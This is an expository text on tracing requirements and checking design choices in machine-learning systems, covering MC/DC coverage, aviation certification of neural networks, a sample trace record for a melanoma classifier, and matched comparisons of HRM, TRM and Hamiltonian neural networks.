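Coverage analysis can also find a mistake when every test passes. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is "A and (B xor C)", where "B xor C" is true if exactly one of B and C is true. The programmer types B instead of A and gets "B and (B xor C)". The team's four tests are FFT, TFF, TTF and TTT, and the faulty program passes all of them. These tests would achieve MC/DC on the correct program but don't on the faulty one, because its output is false whenever B is false, so the two tests with B false can't show whether the xor affects the output. To fill the gap, an engineer goes back to the requirement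 and tries a case such as TFT, for which the program returns false instead of true.

MC/DC has a similar weakness with numerical comparisons. If the requirement is to check whether x is at most 5,000, the tests x = −30,000 and x = 30,000 achieve MC/DC, but a program that wrongly used 500 as its limit would also pass them. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend three tests for a comparison: one at the limit, one slightly below it and one slightly above it.

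### Complaints about cost and paperwork

In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report an industry survey in which many developers called the MC/DC requirement difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant. Hayhurst and Veerhusen think part of the difficulty came from a lack of information about how to do it. The longer tutorial describes how teams create work for themselves, such as by writing all their tests from the source code or measuring coverage before the code is stable. Some teams also expect MC/DC to find errors they should have found earlier, although it is meant to check whether the requirements-based tests were adequate.

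This is a reasonable answer to complaints about wasted effort, but it doesn't show that MC/DC is worth the work when a team does it properly. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* looked at the reasons the standard's committee gave. The committee wanted teams to explore level A logic fully but recognised that testing every combination was impractical. It chose MC/DC as a compromise after three aircraft programmes had applied a similar method from hardware testing. It gave almost no reasons for the weaker measures, stating only that statement coverage was "deemed satisfactory" for level C.

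Holloway's main defence of the standard is that, as of 2012, nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. This record is good evidence for the certification process as a whole, but much weaker evidence for MC/DC or traceability in particular, because the process also includes reviews, safety assessments and a great deal of ordinary testing.

Another complaint is that traceability is mostly paperwork, because a complete set of traces can connect a bad requirement to code that implements it faithfully. Holloway and Graydon (2018) give this some support in *Explicate '78*. They set out the argument implicit in DO-178C, with the evidence for each conclusion, and often found no stated reason why the evidence was enough. At level D, for instance, developers have to show that their high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent,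 and trace to the system requirements. The standard doesn't define "accurate" or explain why these checks suffice. Holloway and Graydon also note that software can fully satisfy its high-level requirements and still not perform its intended function, if those requirements don't properly reflect what the system needs.

DO-178C covers only one part of the safety work. Its users assume that a separate safety process has already produced requirements that cover everything necessary for safety. Holloway argues that, given such requirements, showing that the software meets them also shows that it is safe enough. Traces and coverage analysis help with this by revealing forgotten requirements and unexplained code, but they can't correct a wrong requirement.

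The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, show what can happen when a specification is flawed. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The designers had specified that the software should act on one sensor, so tracing the code to the specification would have shown that the two matched.

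## Tracing a design choice to a requirement when the program is learned

A developer who trains a neural network usually has no low-level requirements, the kind detailed enough to write code from. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this follows from the tasks people use networks for. If engineers could split "recognise a pedestrian" into precise enough steps, they could program it by hand. Computer vision engineers tried this for decades, but networks that learned their own steps did better.

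The chain of traces from the high-level requirement to the running program therefore breaks in the middle. The source code only contains instructions to multiply, add and apply functions such as ReLU, and much the same code could recognise pedestrians or cats, depending on the weights. An engineer can't point to one weight and name the requirement that explains it.

Aravantinos and Diehl wrote that nobody could interpret the role of a particular neuron. Researchers have since worked out much of what happens inside some small networks, such as those trained to do modular addition, though they still disagree about a network called Model B. A reviewer can't expect to read a large image classifier the way an engineer reads a logical expression such as "A and (B or C)".

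### Replacing the missing requirements

Aravantinos and Diehl looked for something that does the same job as low-level requirements. If these are the information from which someone can produce the code, the counterpart for a network is the information from which a training program can produce the weights. They proposed these replacements:

| Hand-written software | Trained network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | High-level requirements |
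| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Hand-written code for the network's layout, plus the weights |
| High-level tests | Validation and test data, with no expectation that every test passes |
| Low-level tests | None |

The learning configuration is everything that affects training other than the data and the architecture, including the loss, the learning rate, the random seeds and the versions of the software and hardware. Together, the three should determine the weights uniquely.

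Design choices fit naturally into this scheme. In the earlier example of a network that should read x1 and ignore x2, cutting the connection from x2 is a decision about the architecture, while penalising that connection's weight is part of the learning configuration. An engineer can link either decision to a requirement, even though the resulting weights are unreadable.

Training data is hard to trace to a requirement in a useful way. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in urban settings, every training picture shows an urban setting, so every picture traces to the whole requirement and the traces don't show why a particular picture was included. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a domain coverage model, which divides the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each picture traces to a part, and each part traces to the requirement. A part with too many pictures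 is probably too broad to be useful, while one with too few may be too narrow or may reveal a gap in the data. They don't say how many is too many. They allow developers to write the coverage model after seeing the data, because they care only about whether the finished documents agree.

A domain coverage model can reveal absent situations, but it can easily miss the correlations that lead to shortcuts. For example, a set of 1,000 photographs of skin lesions might be half malignant and half benign, with a ruler in every malignant photograph and in no benign one. The four categories (malignant, benign, ruler and no ruler) would all look well covered, with 500 photographs each. To reveal the problem, the model must have a category for each combination, such as "malignant, no ruler", which would be empty. Somebody has to suspect the ruler before adding those categories.

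Software offers limited help in assessing whether data sets are complete and representative. The MLEAP consortium, which carried out a two-year research project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), tested methods for doing this. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence these properties and found no method that could isolate even some of them. All the methods needed careful interpretation by experts.

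### Tracing decisions by improvement

The remaining gap is between the weights and the decisions that produced them. A program could link each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, but Aravantinos and Diehl point out that a reviewer wouldn't understand the result. They suggest tracing the engineers' decisions instead. Engineers mostly find a good architecture or learning configuration by trial and error, so they can justify a new version only as an improvement on the previous one.

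The team therefore chooses a metric that suits the task. For instance, the team might accept mistaking a car for a pedestrian but not the reverse. The engineers keep every version of the network, link each to the one before it, and record the metric for both. If they change the metric during the project, they have to check the whole chain of versions again.

Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by delivering only the final network and claiming that the first attempt worked. A rule could require developers to start from a catalogue of simple networks and add one layer at a time, but some networks improve only after several layers are added. The chain of networks might also reveal trade secrets to other companies working on the same aircraft or car.

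SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the anonymous reviews with it. One reviewer praised the chain of versions as an "excellent combination of design and testing traceability" but objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. Another complained that the paper sketches each idea in about half a page and neither proposes nor evaluates a concrete metric. Both objections are fair. The paper shows where a team could put its traces but gives no evidence that these traces catch mistakes.

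Improvement on a metric is also the wrong kind of justification for a developer who wants a particular mechanism. Suppose version 7 of a skin-lesion classifier ignores rulers and classifies 88% of the test pictures correctly. Version 8 gets 93% by using the rulers that doctors at this clinic tend to put beside lesions that worry them. The trace from version 8 to version 7 is complete and the improvement is real, but the change it documents is a move to a shortcut. The planetary-orbit networks pose the same problem, since the Keplerian one had the better score.

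A different metric could help, because version 8 would probably do worse than version 7 on malignant lesions without rulers and benign lesions with them. But to choose that metric, the team would have to know that the ruler shouldn't matter. That has to come from a requirement, since nothing in the chain of versions records it.

### What two certification studies did

Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center tried to fit neural networks into existing aviation standards, starting with level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposes training the network before the software process begins. The software team then receives the trained network as a design and can write code directly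 from it because it consists of simple arithmetic.

This makes the weights part of the low-level requirements, whereas Aravantinos and Diehl count them as part of the source code. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace the weights to anything, and ordinary tests of the high-level requirements are enough. Dmitriev and colleagues write that a trained model can't meet DO-178C's traceability objectives, but that level D software can do without them. They also considered treating the weights as a file of settings, but the standard would then require the team to verify all the behaviour that results from the file.

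The approach is reasonable for software whose failure does little harm. But it doesn't provide evidence about the mechanism, because code that faithfully reproduces the network's arithmetic also reproduces any shortcut.

Level C has objectives for low-level requirements, so the team needed another solution for it. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that finds and reads airport signs in images from an aircraft's camera. At level D, it would only inform the pilots. The level C version could warn them or brake automatically if the aircraft was about to cross a holding position without permission.

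The team used two networks that differ in as many ways as practical. One has a 19-layer core and runs in MATLAB, while the other has a 50-layer core and runs in Python. Different people developed each network and trained it on images from a different flight simulator. An ordinary program, the safety monitor, compares the networks' outputs and marks the system's output as invalid if they identify different signs or locate the sign in different places. Two locations match if the overlap between their bounding boxes is at least 32% of the area the boxes cover together. The team chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

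They also built something close to a domain coverage model. Their data requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and ranges for the camera's distance, height and sideways offset. Tags link each image to the requirements it helps meet, and software counts the images for each tag. In one published table, 552 images have a distance tag, but the four weather tags add up to only 480, so at least 72 images seem to have no weather tag. Such traces are good at exposing gaps like this. But the software counts each tag separately, so the counts wouldn't show whether all the snowy pictures came from the same airport.

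The team analysed 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. It reported that it had met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the networks instead of the final code, and justified 5 through the two-network design. Its table explicitly relies on the two-network design for four objectives, and it isn't clear which one is the fifth:

- reporting derived low-level requirements to the people responsible for safety
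- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
- covering the low-level requirements with tests
- achieving statement coverage

The second network therefore stands in for the traces and coverage analysis normally used to find unexplained functions. It can catch many faults that affect only one network. But if both networks learn the same shortcut, they will agree and the monitor will let the answer through. This is a realistic concern, since Scimeca and colleagues found that three quite different architectures all preferred colour to other cues. Using two simulators reduces the risk, but both sets of images follow the same data requirements, and both networks could use any cue the simulators share.

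Test scores were also the evidence that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, a directly met objective. The networks are the low-level requirements here, so this means that they gave the right answers on the test images. The second network's average precision on its simulated test images was 100% at a strict confidence threshold, but that score doesn't show which mechanism the network used.

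### Draft rules for machine learning in aviation

Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering association SAE International has been preparing a standard specifically for machine learning. EUROCAE calls the standard ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft. The draft covers equipment on aircraft and in air traffic control, but only if the network learns from labelled examples and stops learning before it enters service. Developers can't use it for anything above level C. The committee left reinforcement learning for a second edition.

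In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

EASA is writing regulations at the same time. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (EASA, 2026). The proposal sets general standards for AI that assists or cooperates with people. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply these standards to particular areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March, but as of September EASA had not yet published its responses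 or the second proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). In June, EASA also released draft guidance that extends its earlier work to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate without a person present (EASA, 2026).

Judging by what their drafters have published, both sets of rules mainly require evidence about performance. In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE describe a "performance-based approach" and state that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". EASA suggests that regulators ask how a developer has verified that a model performs its intended function well enough, generalises to new data and withstands disturbances. A model that relied on a shortcut could satisfy all of this if the shortcut also worked in the test data.

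EASA's guidance on explainability comes closest to requiring evidence about the mechanism. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, EASA expects developers and certifiers to understand a safety-related model well enough to trace and justify its behaviour. They can choose a more interpretable architecture, make heatmaps of the parts of an image that influenced the answer, or extract rules from the network. Where they can't fully understand the model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures. A developer can therefore offer evidence about the mechanism, but doesn't have to show that the model uses any particular one.

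The FAA has criticised the draft standard for a different reason. It wants more attention to the finished model and less to the process that produced it. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six properties that the FAA wants developers to specify and measure, including precision, expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input. These are useful to test, but none concerns how the model computes its answers. The FAA also uses "behaviour" to mean a model's output.

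The runway sign classifier may also conflict with EASA's approach. Its two networks have level D assurance inside a level C system. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA won't lower the level of a machine-learning component simply because it is part of a larger system. The classifier's developers justify the lower level with redundancy and a monitor, which is a better argument, but EASA may not accept it.

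A focus on performance makes sense for a regulator, because passengers benefit from a system that reads signs correctly, and two safe systems may work in different ways. The rules leave it to the developer to write any requirement about the mechanism. EASA defines learning assurance as the work that gives adequate confidence that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, so that the model satisfies its applicable requirements. If one of those requirements is that the answer must not depend on a ruler, the developer needs evidence for that too.

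### A trace record for an intended mechanism

A developer who has an intended mechanism already knows part of a low-level requirement. For example, "score these clinical features, then calculate the risk from the scores" describes two steps, even if nobody can program the first one by hand. In ordinary software, a programmer implements the requirement, but when the program is learned, a design choice may only make training more likely to satisfy it. The trace therefore has to include the ways training could have produced a different mechanism.

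The record below combines practices already described and is not an existing standard. It has seven fields: hazard, intended mechanism, design choice, rival mechanisms, predicted signs of each, test and result. The links between hazards, requirements and tests come from aviation, and the use of architecture, data and learning configuration comes from Aravantinos and Diehl. The fields for rival mechanisms and their predicted signs come from the research on shortcuts.

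Suppose a developer wants a classifier to estimate the risk that a skin lesion in a photograph is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It should decide only through named clinical features, and not from rulers or pen marks that doctors have left in the picture. The developer uses a concept bottleneck, in which one part of the model scores the features and another calculates the risk from the scores. The first four fields might read:

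| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model gives a melanoma a low risk because the photograph has no ruler or pen mark, and the patient gets treatment too late. |
| Intended mechanism | The model scores asymmetry, border irregularity and variety of colour from the lesion alone. It calculates the risk from these three scores and nothing else. Adding a ruler or pen mark beside the lesion changes neither the scores nor the risk. |
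| Design choice | *Architecture:* the final formula receives only the three scores. *Training data:* dermatologists rate the three features in every picture. *Learning configuration:* the developer trains the feature scorer on these ratings first, then freezes it and trains the final formula. |
| Rival mechanisms | *Bypass:* information about the ruler reaches the risk without passing through the scores. *Leakage:* a ruler raises the border score. *Ink:* the model counts a pen mark as another colour in the lesion. *Unlisted cue:* the model uses something else, such as the lighting or the type of camera. |

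Size is missing from the features on purpose. A doctor may want to know how wide a lesion is, but a model often can't tell from a photograph unless it includes a ruler. If the developer added size as a feature, the ruler would have a legitimate use, and "ignore rulers" would be the wrong requirement. A better requirement would let the model use the ruler only to estimate the lesion's size. The developer could also ask the doctor to measure the lesion and enter the number separately.

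The design choice makes leakage less likely but doesn't prevent it. Suspicious lesions tend to have irregular borders, and at this clinic they also tend to have rulers beside them. A network trained to predict the dermatologists' border ratings can therefore use the ruler as a clue, even though it was not trained on diagnoses. The ruler can then affect the risk through the border score, even though the final formula receives only three scores with clinically reasonable names.

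The fifth field lists what the developer would expect to see under each mechanism:

| Mechanism | Predicted sign |
|---|---|
| Intended | Adding a ruler or pen mark beside the lesion leaves the scores and the risk unchanged. Changing a score changes the risk as the formula predicts. |
| Bypass | Adding a ruler changes the risk but leaves all three scores unchanged. |
| Leakage | Adding a ruler raises the border score, and the risk rises with it. |
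| Ink | Adding a pen mark raises the colour score, and the risk rises with it. |
| Unlisted cue | Adding a ruler or pen mark may change nothing. The scores or the risk differ between photographs of the same lesion taken in different conditions. |

Suppose the final formula adds the border and colour scores to twice the asymmetry score. One lesion scores 0.2 for asymmetry, 0.3 for the border and 0.1 for colour, which gives a total of 0.8. When the developer edits a ruler into the picture, the total rises to 1.3. The total alone doesn't show why, so the developer checks the three scores. If the border score has risen from 0.3 to 0.8, the cause is leakage, and the developer might add pictures in which rulers appear equally often beside regular and irregular borders. If the three scores haven't changed, the cause is a bypass, perhaps a connection that a programmer forgot to remove.

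The developer should write the predictions before running the tests. Otherwise they could easily see a small change in the risk and decide afterwards that the intended mechanism allows it. "Unchanged" also needs a tolerance, because editing a picture usually alters the scores slightly. The developer could set it by measuring how much the scores change after similar edits that add neither a ruler nor ink, such as pasting a patch of plain skin in the same place.

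The test and result fields stay empty until someone runs the tests. Each entry in them should identify the exact version of the weights tested. The record should keep any failed prediction and the developer's response to it, so that later readers can see whether the developer changed the model or only the requirement.

In DO-178C's terms, the bottleneck would be a derived requirement, because doctors asked only for a reliable estimate of the risk and the developer added the restriction to three features. The restriction could create a hazard, since a melanoma with a symmetrical shape, a smooth border and a single colour would get a low risk estimate even if the model worked as intended. The developer therefore has to report the restriction to the people responsible for patient safety, who may decide that the list of features is too short.

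## Training matched models with and without the design choice

Even if a trace record lists the mechanism that a design choice should produce, someone still has to check whether the choice makes any difference. One way is a matched comparison, in which a developer trains models with and without the choice and keeps them otherwise as alike as possible. Machine learning papers often call this an ablation, but the word also refers to removing a part from an already trained model. That is a different test, because a model trained without the part would have learned to work without it.

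The procedure has five steps:

1. List every bias the design brings, including any that come from the training procedure or the data.
2. Train the full design, then versions with one bias removed. Also start from a plain model and add the biases one at a time, because one bias may matter only when another is present.
3. Keep everything else equal: the data, the number of weights, the compute (the amount of calculation), the starting weights and the effort spent on tuning.
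4. Train each version several times with different random seeds.
5. Compare the versions on a measure chosen beforehand, and check that the difference is larger than the spread between seeds.

The third step sometimes requires two controls. A network that reuses its weights several times does more calculation than an ordinary network with the same number of weights, so the developer needs one control with the same number of weights and another that uses the same amount of compute.

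### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a small network for solving puzzles. It has 27 million weights in two modules, a design inspired by how different brain regions work at different speeds. The high-level module updates slowly and is meant for abstract planning, while the low-level module updates more often and is meant for detailed computation. HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model, scored 34.5%.

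Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer of the same size, which scored about half as high as HRM. They attributed HRM's higher score to its hierarchical structure and a mechanism in the model that sets how many passes it makes over a puzzle. Because the two models differed in both features, the comparison couldn't show which of them mattered.

The organisation that runs the benchmark then varied the parts of HRM separately. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives these results:

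| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with a transformer of equal size | Falls by about 5 points at most |
| Allow two passes per puzzle in training instead of one | Rises by 13 points |
| Always make 16 passes instead of letting the model stop | Changes by a few points |
| Train on 30 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Stays within 4% of the best result |
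| Train only on the evaluation tasks | Falls from 41% to 31% |

HRM is named for its hierarchy, but the hierarchy contributed little compared with the model's repeated passes. HRM feeds its internal state from each pass into the next, and during training it also receives a correction after every pass.

ARC Prize compared HRM with an eight-layer transformer that has about as many weights but uses less compute. HRM applies 24 layers per pass because it runs its two four-layer modules six times in total. ARC Prize also did no tuning for the transformer. Both differences favour HRM, so the hierarchy itself probably adds less than 5 points.

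The last row of the table is about HRM, which trains on the example pairs of the tasks it will be tested on, but not on the test answers. When ARC Prize removed the 560 other tasks from the original training set, HRM kept about three quarters of its score, so most of its ability came from training on the test tasks' examples. When it answers, HRM receives only the new grid and an identifier for the puzzle, not the examples, so it must have learned in training which rule belongs to which identifier.

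Two other teams removed the hierarchy and got similar results. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), Ge, Liao and Poggio describe a version with only a low-level module, enlarged to eight layers, which performed about as well as the original. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), Rodrigues and Kang compared HRM with four other networks of similar size on very hard Sudokus. A transformer that made a single pass solved at most 0.4% of them. One that made 16 passes with a single internal state solved 51.4%, slightly more than HRM.

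That small difference means little, because the 51.4% came from the best of several saved versions of the network, and a version saved two training epochs later solved only 25.4%. Rodrigues and Kang also used the released HRM instead of retraining it. But neither problem could explain the gap between 0.4% and 51.4%, so the evidence that repetition matters is much stronger than the evidence about which repeating network is best.

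### Tuning, seeds and measures

Developers are still building the two-level design into language models such as *Mimir* (2026), which has fewer than two billion weights. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) compared hierarchical and ordinary language models with about 1.2 billion weights each. The hierarchical model's prediction error was 0.278 lower when each model had its own learning-rate schedule, but 0.199 higher in a second experiment with fixed learning rates.

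The second experiment used three seeds per model, and each model's results varied by only about 0.01. On its own, that experiment would have given a highly reproducible result that depended on the learning rate. Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't correct for unequal tuning, because every repetition uses the same settings.

The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) compared HRM with a variant across five seeds. The original predicted 72.79% of grid cells correctly on average and the variant 72.30%, though the variant scored higher in three of the five seeds. When each task counted equally, whatever its size, the original scored higher in all five. A developer who chose the measure after seeing the results could argue either that the two models perform about equally well or that the original is better.

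### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM. A single two-layer network does the work of both modules. It keeps a proposed answer and a separate set of working values, updates the working values several times, and then revises the answer. TRM solved 87.4% of the hard Sudokus, compared with 55.0% for HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau then reversed the design choices one at a time:

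| Version | Sudokus solved | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% | 5 million |
| With HRM's more expensive stopping rule | 86.1% | 5 million |
| With two separate networks | 82.4% | 10 million |
| Without averaging the weights over training | 79.9% | 5 million |
| With four layers and fewer updates | 79.5% | 10 million |
| With self-attention, as in a transformer | 74.7% | 7 million |
| With fewer updates per pass | 73.7% | 5 million |
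| Learning only from the final updates in each pass | 56.5% | 5 million |
| HRM | 55.0% | 27 million |

The seven losses add up to 79 points, although TRM beats HRM by only 32.4, because the effects of the choices overlap. A TRM that learns only from the final updates is already almost as weak as HRM, so reversing the other choices as well can't lower its score much further. Each loss therefore measures how much the finished design depends on one choice, not how much that choice contributed to the 32.4-point gain. Working out the contributions would require training every combination of the seven choices, which means 128 versions, or 640 runs at five seeds per version. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Sudoku runs took up to 36 hours each.

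The row for two separate networks also changes two things, because the second network doubles the number of weights. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that larger networks overfitted this small data set, so the extra weights may have caused the lower accuracy. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) repeated the comparison with equal numbers of weights on five kinds of problem. Separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku, shared modules did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, and neither was better overall.

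"Hierarchy" combines at least two biases, having two internal states and having two networks, and in TRM the two states seem to help. When Jolicoeur-Martineau made TRM carry only one state from pass to pass, it solved 71.9% of the Sudokus, and with seven states it solved 77.6%. The results also depend on the task. Replacing self-attention with a simpler layer raised the Sudoku score by 12.7 points but reduced the score on large mazes from 85.3% to zero.

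Learning only from the final updates saves memory, and HRM does it too. Wang and colleagues justified it by assuming that the internal state eventually stops changing. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested this assumption with Sudokus that had only one row or one cell missing. HRM kept the right answer only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes failed throughout on a puzzle with a single blank. Adding easier puzzles to the training data fixed these failures and raised accuracy on the hard Sudokus from 55.0% to 59.9%. Ren and Liu then had ten saved versions of the network solve each puzzle with its digits relabelled in several ways, and took a majority vote. This raised accuracy to 96.9% without changing the architecture.

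Ren and Liu concluded that HRM works more like a guesser than a reasoner. Its average error over many puzzles falls smoothly from pass to pass, but its error on a single hard puzzle tends to stay level for many passes and then suddenly drop to zero. Rodrigues and Kang describe the same model as gradually refining its solution, but much of their evidence consists of averages over puzzles, which would fall gradually even if the model solved each puzzle in a single jump. Ren and Liu's account better fits the individual puzzles they plotted.

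### Hamiltonian neural networks

Physicists describe a system such as a pendulum by its positions q and momenta p, which together form its state z. If H(q, p) is the system's total energy, called the Hamiltonian, the motion follows from

dz/dt = J∇H

Here ∇H lists the slopes of H along each coordinate, and J is a fixed matrix that swaps the two halves of the list and reverses the sign of one half, so dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q. A Hamiltonian neural network (HNN) learns a single quantity, Ĥ, and calculates the motion from its slopes. The usual alternative, a neural ODE, learns the rates of change dz/dt directly.

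HNNs predict pendulums and similar systems much better than neural ODEs do, and researchers generally credited their physics, especially the conservation of energy. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, listed four biases that HNNs contain:

- The network models rates of change instead of future states. Neural ODEs do this too.
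- Positions change only through velocities, and forces change only the velocities. This is second-order structure, which some HNNs get by splitting the energy into kinetic and potential parts.
- The motion conserves the learned energy Ĥ.
- The motion is symplectic. Among other things, this means that a group of nearby states keeps its volume as it moves, so there are no points that attract everything around them.

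To test the last of these, the team needed a way to add it to a neural ODE without adding the others. Let F(z) be the rates of change that the neural ODE predicts, and DF the table of F's slopes. On an unrestricted state space, F is symplectic exactly when J·DF is symmetric, and then some Hamiltonian exists that would produce the same motion. Gruver and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss:

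‖(J·DF)ᵀ − J·DF‖²

The penalty is zero when the motion is symplectic and grows as the motion becomes less so. Even at its best strength, it made almost no difference to long-range predictions. In systems with more than a few moving parts, networks that were closer to symplectic tended to predict worse.

Second-order structure was easier to add. The team set dq/dt equal to the velocity and had the network predict only the acceleration. Across five seeds, this brought the neural ODE close to the HNN's accuracy on many systems, and HNNs did considerably worse without the structure. This is good evidence because the team tested both adding the structure and removing it.

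A gap remained for systems described by angles, such as a chain of pendulums. Gruver and colleagues think this is because the energy formula is much simpler than the acceleration formula, so the HNN has an easier function to learn. The gap disappeared for springs described in ordinary coordinates, where the two formulas are about equally complicated. On a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, however, the plain neural ODE did best. In simulated robots, whose motors and contacts change the energy, HNNs did worse than plain neural ODEs, and neural ODEs with second-order structure did best.

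### Conserving the wrong energy

An HNN conserves its learned energy by construction. The rate at which Ĥ changes along a predicted path is

dĤ/dt = ∇Ĥᵀ J ∇Ĥ = (∂Ĥ/∂q)(∂Ĥ/∂p) − (∂Ĥ/∂p)(∂Ĥ/∂q) = 0

The two terms cancel whatever Ĥ is, so the equation holds even for an untrained network with random weights. It doesn't guarantee anything about the true energy H. Training only compares the predicted motion with the real motion, and the predicted motion depends on the slopes of Ĥ. Two functions with similar slopes everywhere can still have very different values.

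Suppose the true energy of a weight on a spring is H = (q² + p²)/2, and the network learns Ĥ = (q² + p²)/2 + 0.1q, so its slope in the q direction is wrong by 0.1 everywhere. If the weight starts at rest at q = 1, the true energy is 0.5 and the learned energy is 0.6. The weight actually swings to q = −1 and back, but the network predicts that it will swing to q = −1.2. The learned energy there is still 0.72 − 0.12 = 0.6, but the true energy is 0.72, which is 44% too high.

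In this example the error disappears again as the weight swings back. Gruver and colleagues found that in their longer test runs, the energy error grew roughly in proportion to time for both HNNs and neural ODEs. HNNs conserved the true energy no better than neural ODEs that predicted the motion equally well.

An HNN therefore perfectly enforces conservation of a quantity the developer may not care about. A requirement that "the model shall conserve energy" should specify the true energy, and a test should calculate that energy from the known formula instead of using the network's output.

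### When the starting weights supply the bias

Developers usually start training from random weights, but they can choose starting weights to suit a family of tasks. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, did this with meta-learning, training each network on many small tasks to find starting weights from which it could learn a new task in a single step. They trained 430 models this way across four common architectures.

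One test used handwritten characters from many alphabets. After seeing five examples of each of 20 characters, the networks had to sort new examples:

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-learned start, one step | Meta-learned on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
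| LSTM (reads the image piece by piece) | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

A bias that people credit to an architecture can come from the starting weights instead. The convolutional network leads the transformer by almost 62 points when both start from random weights, but by about 5 points when both start from meta-learned weights. The transformer with meta-learned starting weights also beats the convolutional network that started from random weights.

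Architecture mattered more when the new tasks were less like the meta-training tasks. With only ancient alphabets in meta-training, the transformer lost 34 points and the convolutional network lost 5. In a modular arithmetic task, all the networks learned well with moduli up to 20 but failed badly with moduli from 21 to 40. Some did worse than networks started from random weights, probably because they fit the new numbers to patterns they had already learned.

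This study isn't a perfectly matched comparison either. The meta-learning method also learned how far and in which direction to adjust each weight, while the randomly started networks used a standard training rule. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of the starting weights and the learned adjustments.

Developers face the same problem when they fine-tune an existing model. If the version with the design choice starts from pretrained weights and the version without it starts from random ones, the comparison mostly measures the effect of pretraining. Both versions need the same pretraining. If the design choice changes the architecture so much that the old weights no longer fit, the developer may have to pretrain both versions from scratch, which is often too expensive for a large language model.

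### Gains without the mechanism and mechanisms without a gain

A good matched comparison supports a claim about what a design choice tends to do, but the choice can raise the score without making the trained model work in the intended way. HRM, for example, is designed to refine its answer over repeated passes. ARC Prize trained one version with up to 16 passes and another with only one, then had both answer after a single pass. The version trained with more passes scored more than 15 points higher, even though neither was refining its answer.

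TRM seems to behave similarly. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined one released version in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*. After the first round of recursion it solved 38.25% of the tasks, which is 94% of the 40.50% it solved after the fourth and last. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle helped more than the later rounds did, adding 10.75 points. If the designers wanted the model to improve its answer over many steps, it mostly doesn't, at least on these tasks, though training with many steps may have helped make it accurate.

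A mechanism can also be present without improving the score. Wang and colleagues found that after training on Sudoku, activity in HRM's high-level state was spread over about three times as many dimensions as activity in its low-level state, whereas before training there was almost no difference. Rodrigues and Kang altered the two states in the trained model and found that they had different roles, yet their network with a single state solved about as many Sudokus. The roles also differed somewhat from the planned ones. The high-level state held the developing solution in Sudoku, but in mazes the low-level state carried the route until the last pass.

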